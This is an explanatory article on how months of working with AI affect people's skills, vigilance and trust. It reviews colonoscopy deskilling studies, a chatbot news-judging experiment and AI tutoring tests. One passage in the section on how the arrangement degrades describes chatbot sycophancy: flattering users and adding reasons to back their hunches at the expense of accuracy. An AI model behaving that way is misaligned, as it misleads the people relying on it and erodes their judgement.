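# How long-running work between people and AI systems goes wrong: dependence, drift in judgement and misplaced trust

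## What changes when people work with an AI for months

Long-running human–AI work is work in which a person or team uses the same AI system, or successive versions of it, for weeks, months or years. The system may be a detector that marks suspicious spots on a medical image. More often it is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write and converse from large amounts of text. It may also be a coding agent, which writes, runs and changes software over many steps with limited supervision. Psychologists, physicians and computer scientists study whether people keep their skills, whether they go on checking the output, whether their beliefs move towards what the AI affirms, and whether work continues when the tool is missing. Some studies report lost ability, while others report that people later do better without help than they would have if they had never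 used the AI.

### An analyst and her weekly report

Take an analyst at a retail chain who writes a report every Monday on the previous week's sales. In January she starts giving the sales tables to a chatbot, which drafts the text. She edits the draft and sends it to her managers.

The analyst's trust is an attitude, the expectation that the chatbot's draft will be good enough to act on, while her reliance is behaviour, putting the draft's paragraphs into the report whatever she feels about them. Lee and See (2004) made this distinction in *Trust in Automation*, a review that researchers on AI still cite. They described how beliefs feed an attitude, which shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way. With a meeting at nine, the analyst may send a draft she doubts, and on a quiet afternoon she may write the report herself although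 she thinks the chatbot would have managed.

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or that the person should have checked. If the draft blames a fall in sales on a public holiday that was in a different week, the analyst over-relies by passing that sentence on. She also over-relies if she skips a figure she should have checked, even if it happens to be right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which counts only accepting incorrect advice, and calls rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also includes delegating a decision the person should have kept. The wider meaning is more useful for work that lasts months, because a habit of not checking can form while the output is still correct.

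Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. Lee and See called the mismatches overtrust and distrust, and said that good trust is specific to each function of a system. A chatbot may copy totals from a table almost without error but be poor at explaining why they changed. An analyst who had the same moderate trust in everything it produced would trust the totals too little and the explanations too much.

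If an analyst's report does not go out because the chatbot is down, she has become dependent on the AI, meaning she cannot, or will not, do the work without it. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a single instance and dependence as a pattern, and note that each can arise without the other. For example, an analyst who checks every line of the AI's drafts may still be unable to start a draft herself.

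If an analyst does worse work without her chatbot, that does not prove the chatbot has harmed her, since a surveyor also does worse work without instruments. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the output of one working episode (Yₜ) from the state in which the person enters the next (Xₜ₊₁), including their knowledge, habits and biases. An analyst can produce a good report every week while she is learning, standing still or getting worse. Finding the AI's effect on her requires comparing her state after months of using it with the state she would have reached by another route, such as using a different tool or none.

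### How the arrangement can degrade

The analyst's skill can fade. Before January she knew that a sudden jump in one region usually meant a duplicate entry in the tables. After half a year of editing prose, she no longer opens the tables, and she misses the duplicate. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It shows up in unassisted performance, meaning how well she does the task without the AI. One observational study reported such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the decline of mental arithmetic a minor loss, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, because the skills at risk, such as critical reasoning and writing, are broad and the models are not reliable enough to replace them.

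She may also keep her skill but check less. In the second week she compares every number with the source, by the tenth she looks only at the totals, and by the thirtieth she reads only for typing errors. Researchers call this automation complacency, reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. It is one form of drift in judgement, a change in what a person accepts, checks or believes that is too gradual to notice at each step.

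Beliefs can drift in the same way. If the drafts credit promotions for every good week, the analyst may start to do the same, even when she isn't using the AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical trainees took advice from an AI with a systematic bias. The trainees later reproduced the bias in decisions they made alone, but they were also slightly more accurate on the kind of case the AI had got right. A team that checks AI work only lightly can build up cognitive debt, the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to maintain it.

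The AI can also change while the analyst stays the same. Long-conversation drift is change in an AI's behaviour or accuracy as a conversation or project grows longer. If she has kept one thread going since January, by spring the chatbot may ignore her early instruction to leave out returned goods, or repeat an old mistake as settled fact. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can make this worse. If she hints that the northern stores are badly run, the chatbot may start adding reasons to its drafts to support that view. Allan Brooks's false mathematical discovery is an example of what such agreement can lead to. The provider may also replace the model behind the chatbot overnight.

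These changes can compound. An analyst who has stopped reading the tables is less likely to notice that the chatbot has started to miscount returns. In an example from Lee and See, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Warnings from the control room

Engineers met this difficulty in process plants and cockpits decades before chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating a task erodes the skill needed to supervise it. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires physical skills, which deteriorate without use. It also requires knowledge of the process, which people build by acting and seeing the result, and recall well only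 if they use it often. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, even though months of watching have weakened it.

Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where very little happened. She expected operators to monitor a system badly if it had run acceptably for a long time, and she doubted that making them keep a log would help, since a person can copy down a reading without taking it in. The people minding automated plants in her day relied on their experience of running such plants by hand, which their successors would not have. The last irony she described was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her remedies included a short spell of manual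 control in every shift and practice on simulators.

For the analyst, the equivalent would be writing one report a month without the AI. The analogy is limited because a plant operator may have only minutes or seconds to react, while the analyst can hold a draft back until she has checked it. Bainbridge also argued from what psychologists knew about skill and attention. She did not measure how quickly ability fades, and any claim about months of AI use needs that figure.

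In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse, disuse and abuse, terms that are still used. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, and Parasuraman and Riley observed that it can promote both misuse and disuse. If the analyst's manager cuts the time for her report from a day to an hour because the chatbot now writes it, her failure to check the draft is misuse that began with the manager's decision.

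### Why evidence over months is scarce

De Jong (2026) complains in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments on AI advice fit into a single session, and counts of published work support this. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on 39 systems that pair people with language models. Researchers had studied behaviour in real-world use for only two of the systems, one for three days and the other for more than six months. Even studies described as longitudinal, meaning that they measure the same people repeatedly, can be brief. *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research* (Kjærup, Skov and colleagues, 2021) analysed 106 of them from CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, covering 1982 to 2019. Twenty-five ran for a year or longer and 16 for two weeks or less, while 22 gave no clear duration. Long studies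 cost more, and participants drop out, which skews the results if those who leave differ from those who stay.

The choice of participants also makes deskilling hard to detect. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers. Many set tasks unrelated to what the participants were good at. People can't lose a skill they never developed, so a study of such people could not detect deskilling however long it ran.

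Researchers also can't assume that short-term results will hold over longer periods. In the first hour, a tool's novelty still affects how people use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering quiz questions together, suggests that people might later grow overconfident after good experiences, or might learn where the AI fails and rely on it more wisely. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who used more AI help on logic puzzles developed less skill in the short term, particularly when they did less of the reasoning themselves, but it leaves open whether the pattern lasts. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, notes that deskilling may emerge only after months or years, so the absence of harm in an hour-long session is not evidence against it.

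A longer study is harder to interpret because the AI changes during it. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, point out that developers can easily update AI tools and that both users and systems evolve during a long deployment. If the analyst's reports contain twice as many errors in May, and the provider replaced the model that month, the errors alone will not show whether the analyst or the model got worse.

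Many researchers measure trust by asking participants how much they trust the system. Raees and Papangelis object that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Behaviour is a better measure. In 20 of their 22 experiments, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise, so researchers could count how often someone abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that this method fails with chatbots because influence spreads over many exchanges and there is often no single decision to score. The analyst, for example, never writes her own draft first, so there is nothing to compare the final report with.

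De Jong observes that studies following people over repeated sessions measure whether they rely on the AI appropriately, but do not test whether they can still reason alone. Even a perfect measure of reliance would not show this. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a survey in three waves, reports a substantial drop by the third wave in participants' confidence that they could solve difficult problems alone, or verify an answer. It interprets the drop as erosion of skill. But confidence is a person's own estimate of their ability, and it may fall because the ability has fallen or because people have become more realistic about what they could do all along.

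Ibrahim and colleagues concede that empirical evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models is limited, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. That is a good reason to develop better measures, but it doesn't show that the harm exists.

### Experiments, logs and before-and-after comparisons

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, then have everyone do the task unaided. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of such experiments, which found both effects named in its title. The strength of a finding still depends on details such as how the data are analysed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-examined a classroom experiment in which pupils with unrestricted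 AI help did much better in mathematics practice and then worse on an exam without it. The drop was statistically fragile once the analysis accounted for pupils being grouped in classes, which leaves far fewer independent units than there are pupils. Pupils whose AI tutor guided them in steps also did better in practice, and showed no detectable difference on the exam. Long experiments of this kind are hard to run, because few employers will keep half their staff away from an AI for a year.

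Usage logs, the records that software keeps of requests, edits and approvals, cover real work by many people over long periods. But they are poor evidence of causes, as Kjærup and colleagues note of studies that reuse data from online services. Suppose the logs show that the analyst spent twenty minutes on each draft in January and four in June. She may have grown complacent, or she may have learned where the chatbot makes mistakes and now check only those parts. Colleagues who stopped using the tool because they disliked it will be missing from the June data. The logs also don't record how anyone performs without the AI.

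A before-and-after comparison measures the same people, or the same workplace, before the AI arrives and again after months of use. If people work unaided both times, the comparison can test directly for deskilling. But people would have changed over those months anyway, through practice, ageing or a different workload. If the analyst writes a report without the chatbot in July and it is worse than the one she wrote in December, the chatbot may be the cause, but the July figures may also have been messier, or she may now have two other reports to write. A comparison group that never received the AI would help separate these explanations. Without one, researchers have to show that nothing else important changed in between.

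## Endoscopists who worked with AI polyp detection

Colonoscopy suits a before-and-after comparison because hospitals already record each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Adenomas are benign growths that can turn into cancer, and they are the main targets of the examination. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen while slowly withdrawing the tube. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

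The AI analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp, typically with a box. The doctor steers the camera, so the AI can't mark a growth behind a fold unless the doctor brings it into view. The doctor also decides whether each mark is right. In trials the AI usually helps. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Those trials did not examine whether using the AI changes how well a doctor does when it is off.

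### Four Polish centres, before and after

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

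Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

To see whether luck could produce such a gap, suppose that nothing had changed and both groups shared one true rate. The best estimate of it is 371 adenoma patients out of 1,443, or 25.7%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two groups this large, is then

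√[0.257 × 0.743 × (1/795 + 1/648)] ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

The observed difference of 6.05 points is 2.6 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about nine times in a thousand, which matches the paper's p-value of 0.0089. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, or from about one patient in 60 to about one in 10.

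Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist quoted in The Hospitalist, objected that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a dataset. He is right about individual doctors. The average doctor in the study did about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 after, so the standard error of the change in one doctor's rate is around 10 percentage points. Pooling the 19 doctors reduces it to 2.3 points.

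The simple pooled calculation has a weakness too: it treats every colonoscopy as independent, although each doctor did dozens. Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a model that gave each doctor a separate baseline and adjusted for patients' age and sex. In that model, the odds of finding an adenoma after the AI was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

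The fall was uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily explain. Detection fell at all four centres, and most at the two that had started highest. The paper mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why those two centres fell furthest, but it would not by itself lower the average across all four. The result also depends so heavily on five doctors that it is less secure than its p-value suggests.

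The drop in detection also seems to have been mostly in less dangerous growths. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. These counts are too small to rule out harm.

### What else changed that winter

Doctors' exposure to AI was not randomised, and the number of procedures also rose between the autumn and the winter, from 795 to 1,382 (734 with AI and 648 without). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a more intense schedule might have left doctors tired or short of time.

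Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Since the study counted only diagnostic procedures, the doctors' total workload may have grown by much less than that count did. But this explanation also strengthens the objection that the patients differed between the two periods, because people from a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas than the patients of the previous autumn.

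The later group of patients had more men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should have raised detection, and a lower median age (59 against 62), which should have lowered it. The model adjusts for age only by splitting patients at 60, so it treats a patient of 61 and one of 80 alike. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou thinks the adjusted results are probably still somewhat distorted, and notes that the paper leaves unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomised to go without it. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Those data could have shown whether the doctors were simply hurrying.

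With AI, doctors found adenomas in 186 of those 734 patients (25.3%). This was also below the 28.4% from before they had AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the patients had stayed the same and only unaided work had got worse, the rate with AI should have risen above the old level, as it does in most trials. If the winter's patients had fewer adenomas to find, one would expect lower rates in both groups.

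Budzyń and colleagues instead interpret the same numbers as showing that the doctors had become less attentive and that the AI made up only part of the loss. Both interpretations fit the Polish data. Budzyń and colleagues add that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because using it may already have made some doctors in the unaided groups worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in the unaided group of each trial had worked with AI. Laboratory tasks give researchers more control over the cases. In one, people judged news with a chatbot for a month, and their unassisted accuracy also fell.

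### Lost skill or lost attention

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The study's design supports him, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI and so hardly lacked practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when deciding without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking polyps. If that happened in Poland, the fall in detection is closer to automation complacency that carried over to colonoscopies without AI than to deskilling in the strict sense.

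Clearer cases of deskilling among experienced professionals involve much longer gaps in practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may recover faster than one who no longer knows what to look for, so the two may need different remedies.

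In December 2025 the journal that had published the Polish study printed several letters about it. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be reallocating skill, getting less practice at spotting polyps and putting more effort into exposing the whole lining and judging what they find. The Polish study did not measure those other tasks, so it neither supports nor refutes the idea. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to the letters, calling their work hypothesis-generating. They compared the result to the weakening of pilots' manual flying under heavy automation, but said the field still needed good clinical studies to determine whether the effect was real.

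### Three years in Yokohama

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They followed colonoscopies at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it. After excluding beginners' procedures and several groups of patients, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

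The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum chart, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when the doctor does not, so a lasting change in the detection rate changes the slope of the line. They drew separate charts for strong detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and for weaker ones. Without AI, the strong detectors kept improving over the three years, and the weaker detectors showed no significant change. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference report of the same study, gives overall detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

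An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result as reassuring but noted that it came from a single hospital and that the team included developers of the AI. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.)

A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so the strong detectors might have improved faster without it. The charts are also less reliable for individual doctors than for groups, because the matched sample contains only about 44 unaided colonoscopies per doctor. The study is good evidence against a steep, lasting decline at this hospital, but it can't rule out a small loss hidden by ordinary learning.

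In February 2026 the journal published a different objection, Henry and East's *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They pointed out that doctors working without AI had found more of the most serious lesions, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team confirmed the figures in *Reply to Henry and East*. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers made up 1.8% and 0.7%.

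The counts behind these percentages make the first difference look much smaller. The doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in two groups of equal size. The percentages appear to be shares of all lesions found, and doctors using AI found many more small adenomas, which made the serious ones a smaller share. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, since the doctors found 31 without AI and 16 with it. The reply attributes that gap to differences between the patients that the matching missed. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and it is hard to believe that a doctor would overlook something that size because the AI had drawn a box around a tiny polyp.

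The detection rate has been a useful measure because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. If AI raises the rate by finding more tiny adenomas, it may no longer predict how many cancers a doctor prevents. This broader point from Henry and East also applies to the Polish study. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

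### Norwegian doctors after the AI was switched off

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested unaided performance more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial published in June 2026. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers analysed 5,013 procedures done between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori is also a co-author of the Polish study.

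The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three ended lower than they started and three ended higher. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first, so there was no clear sign that they had learned from the AI or been harmed by it.

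The same calculation as for the Polish figures gives a fall of 1.1 points for the experienced doctors, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. These data are consistent with a lasting drop of three or four points, but not with one of six. The trial could also have missed a decline limited to polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

| Study | Doctors | Colonoscopies | Timing of the unaided work | Unaided detection |
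|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19, all experienced | 1,443 | Three months before AI and three months after its arrival, on AI-off days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53, no beginners | 4,712 | Over three years, in rooms without AI | No decline; strong detectors improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 13, six of them experienced | 5,013 | Before AI and after its removal | No significant change |

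Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of attention might fade once the AI is gone. This could explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ, but it doesn't explain why doctors in Yokohama, who also alternated between working with and without AI, did not get worse.

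The length of observation may explain more of the difference. If skill dipped in the first three months and recovered as doctors learned when to look for themselves, the dip would show up in the Polish data but might not be visible in a three-year trend. Measuring the Polish doctors again after a year or two would test this. Or skill may not have dipped at all, and the winter's patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. On present evidence, a large, permanent loss of skill among experienced endoscopists looks unlikely. A temporary loss remains possible, and it would matter to the patients examined while it lasted.

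Results for trainees can't settle whether working with AI erodes existing skill, because trainees are still acquiring it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six Polish endoscopists and found that those trained with AI scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. With only six people, differences in talent or teaching could easily produce this result.

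### Practice without the AI

The most common proposal is regular work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods without AI, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing performance with and without AI separately. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, who wrote another of the December letters, want sessions without AI and structured tests of competence for trainees.

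Regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skill. In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in 47% of their procedures after it was introduced, and detection fell in those procedures. If the AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, propose simulations in which the AI and the doctor disagree, so that trainees learn to notice when they trust it too much or too little.

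The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy adopted safeguards in December 2025. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, says that doctors should be competent in standard endoscopy before they use AI, should learn not to rely on it exclusively, and should have their detection rates monitored before, during and after its introduction. To reduce over-reliance, it also suggests making false alarms less prominent and the AI's decisions easier to understand. At least 80% of the experts voting agreed with each statement. The statements rest on expert opinion because the society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence.

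Monitoring detection rates is sensible, but it works poorly for one doctor at a time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a doctor would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before starting to use the AI and another 800 after. A hospital can notice a fall sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but it won't know whose work has changed. Mori told Lenharo in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

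## A month of judging news with a chatbot

Researchers know the right answers in a laboratory task, unlike in a colonoscopy. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) used such a task to test whether a chatbot that corrects people's mistakes about the news also teaches them to recognise fake news on their own.

### Three sessions, twelve conversations

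Rani and colleagues recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Twenty-eight dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67. Each completed a 40-minute session at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks.

In each session, participants looked at four headlines with images, two real and two produced with AI, and judged alone whether each was real or fake. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and could search the web. The researchers instructed it to persuade people of the right answer, adapting a method that Thomas Costello and colleagues had used to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A conversation could last up to nine rounds. At the end, participants judged four new items without help.

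Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points when people had the chatbot's help. When their first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when it was right, they almost always kept it. But the benefit did not carry over to new items that people judged alone. Their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower at the end of the week 4 session than at the end of the week 0 session. Since each person judged only four new items per session, this fall amounts to about six people in ten getting one more item wrong. It followed only twelve conversations per person with the chatbot, in sessions that added up to two hours.

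Judgements made at the start of a session are a better measure of lasting ability, because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Compared with week 0, the accuracy of these judgements was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. The 95% confidence interval for the week 4 change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no lasting change.

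Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the steeper fall at the end of sessions came from short-term dependence on the AI or from tiredness. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two falls differed. They are 8.5 points apart, and the published statistics imply a standard error of about 6 points for that gap, so chance alone would produce one at least that wide about one time in six.

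### More agreement, but no less questioning

Rani and colleagues also describe participants as moving from active questioning of the chatbot to passive agreement with it. Their counts show the agreement but not the decline in questioning. Signs of agreement rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. Questions and challenges to the chatbot rose too, from 12.8% to 17.7% in week 2, and then slipped to 15.6%, which was still above the starting level. Expressions of independent thinking stayed at around 7% throughout. (The paper's discussion gives somewhat different figures for agreement and questioning.)

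To get these percentages, the researchers searched the conversations for words and phrases from lists that another language model had generated. The list for agreement includes "okay", "sure" and "got it", so a bored participant who typed one of these to move on would count as agreeing. The chatbot's questions to participants also became rarer, falling from 36.0% to 25.7%, which gave people fewer openings to explain their reasoning.

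Participants may have been right to agree with the chatbot more. Before the study, the researchers had tried it on 55 news items and removed the six it got wrong. A participant who noticed that the chatbot kept being right, and so argued less, was calibrating their trust correctly. With those six items removed, the study provides little evidence about whether people would have accepted wrong answers more readily by the fourth week.

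The researchers also sorted participants into five groups based on their written comments about the experience in weeks 0 and 4. They classed 14 people as developing dependence, eight as growing more sceptical and 18 as coming to believe that the AI was teaching them. The boundaries between these groups are doubtful. The researchers use the same participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Rani and colleagues also say that the 18 who felt they were learning were getting worse, but report the decline only for the whole sample.

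### Why only the fakes got harder to judge

Almost all of the decline in end-of-session accuracy came from fake items. Accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points with each two-week step, or 26 points over the study. On real items it fell by 1.5 points per step, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to trust the AI to verify the news became less vigilant about suspicious items. But participants did not make fewer mistakes on real items, as they would have if they had simply become more inclined to call everything real. Either they had become worse at telling real items from fake ones, or the fakes had become more convincing.

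The chatbot's advice may be part of the explanation. In the conversations about fakes that the researchers analysed, it encouraged people to check other news outlets in 83% of cases and drew attention to flaws in the image in only 23%. One participant wrote in week 4 that the AI had taught them to cross-check credible sources. Cross-checking is useful when reading news at home, but it is little use to someone who has to judge from only a headline and a picture. People who picked up this habit and stopped inspecting the images would miss fakes, but could still judge real photographs as well as before. The study did not test this explanation.

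A simpler explanation is that the fakes in week 4 were better made. The researchers spread 49 items across the three sessions and do not report whether the sessions were equally difficult. Their statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between items. With so few fakes available for each session, two or three unusually convincing ones could lower everyone's score, and recruiting more participants would not fix that.

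A control group would have helped show whether the chatbot made people worse at detecting fakes. People who judged the same items in the same weeks without a chatbot would have faced the same hard fakes and had the same chance to get bored by the third session. (Participants earned a flat fee however well they did.) Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such group, a weakness their study shares with the Polish research on endoscopists. Their study shows that people did not learn to detect fakes from the chatbot, but it gives only weak evidence that the chatbot made them worse.

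### Ten minutes of help with fractions

The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* did have control groups, but each lasted about 15 minutes rather than a month. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific and analysed the results of 1,058. They randomly assigned each person to work with or without an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and appeared beside the problems.

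In the first experiment, everyone had 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant, and both groups did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Since a wrong guess carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

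The second experiment repeated the first with more people and better controls. The third used reading comprehension, with five questions before the assistant disappeared and three after. While it was available, people in the fraction experiments solved more problems with it than the control group did without it. Once it was gone, they did worse:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control group |
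|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact of how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without help before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

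A stricter comparison, limited to people who had answered all three opening questions correctly, found a gap similar to the original 6 points. The AI group later solved 78% of the final problems and the control group 85%. But some of the gap may come from the different instructions each group received. In the second experiment, the instructions encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, while they encouraged the AI group to use the AI. The instructions in the reading experiment differed in a similar way.

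Some of it also comes from practice. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one. People in the control group had worked it out for themselves a few minutes before, whereas many in the AI group had only copied the answer. Missing out on practice is a real drawback of using AI, but it is not the loss of an existing skill. The reading experiment is less open to this objection because its final questions used new texts.

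How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the high score among non-users suggests that the more able or determined people chose to do without it. The groups had scored about equally on the opening test, but that test had only three easy sums, so it is a poor guide to who will persist with harder ones.

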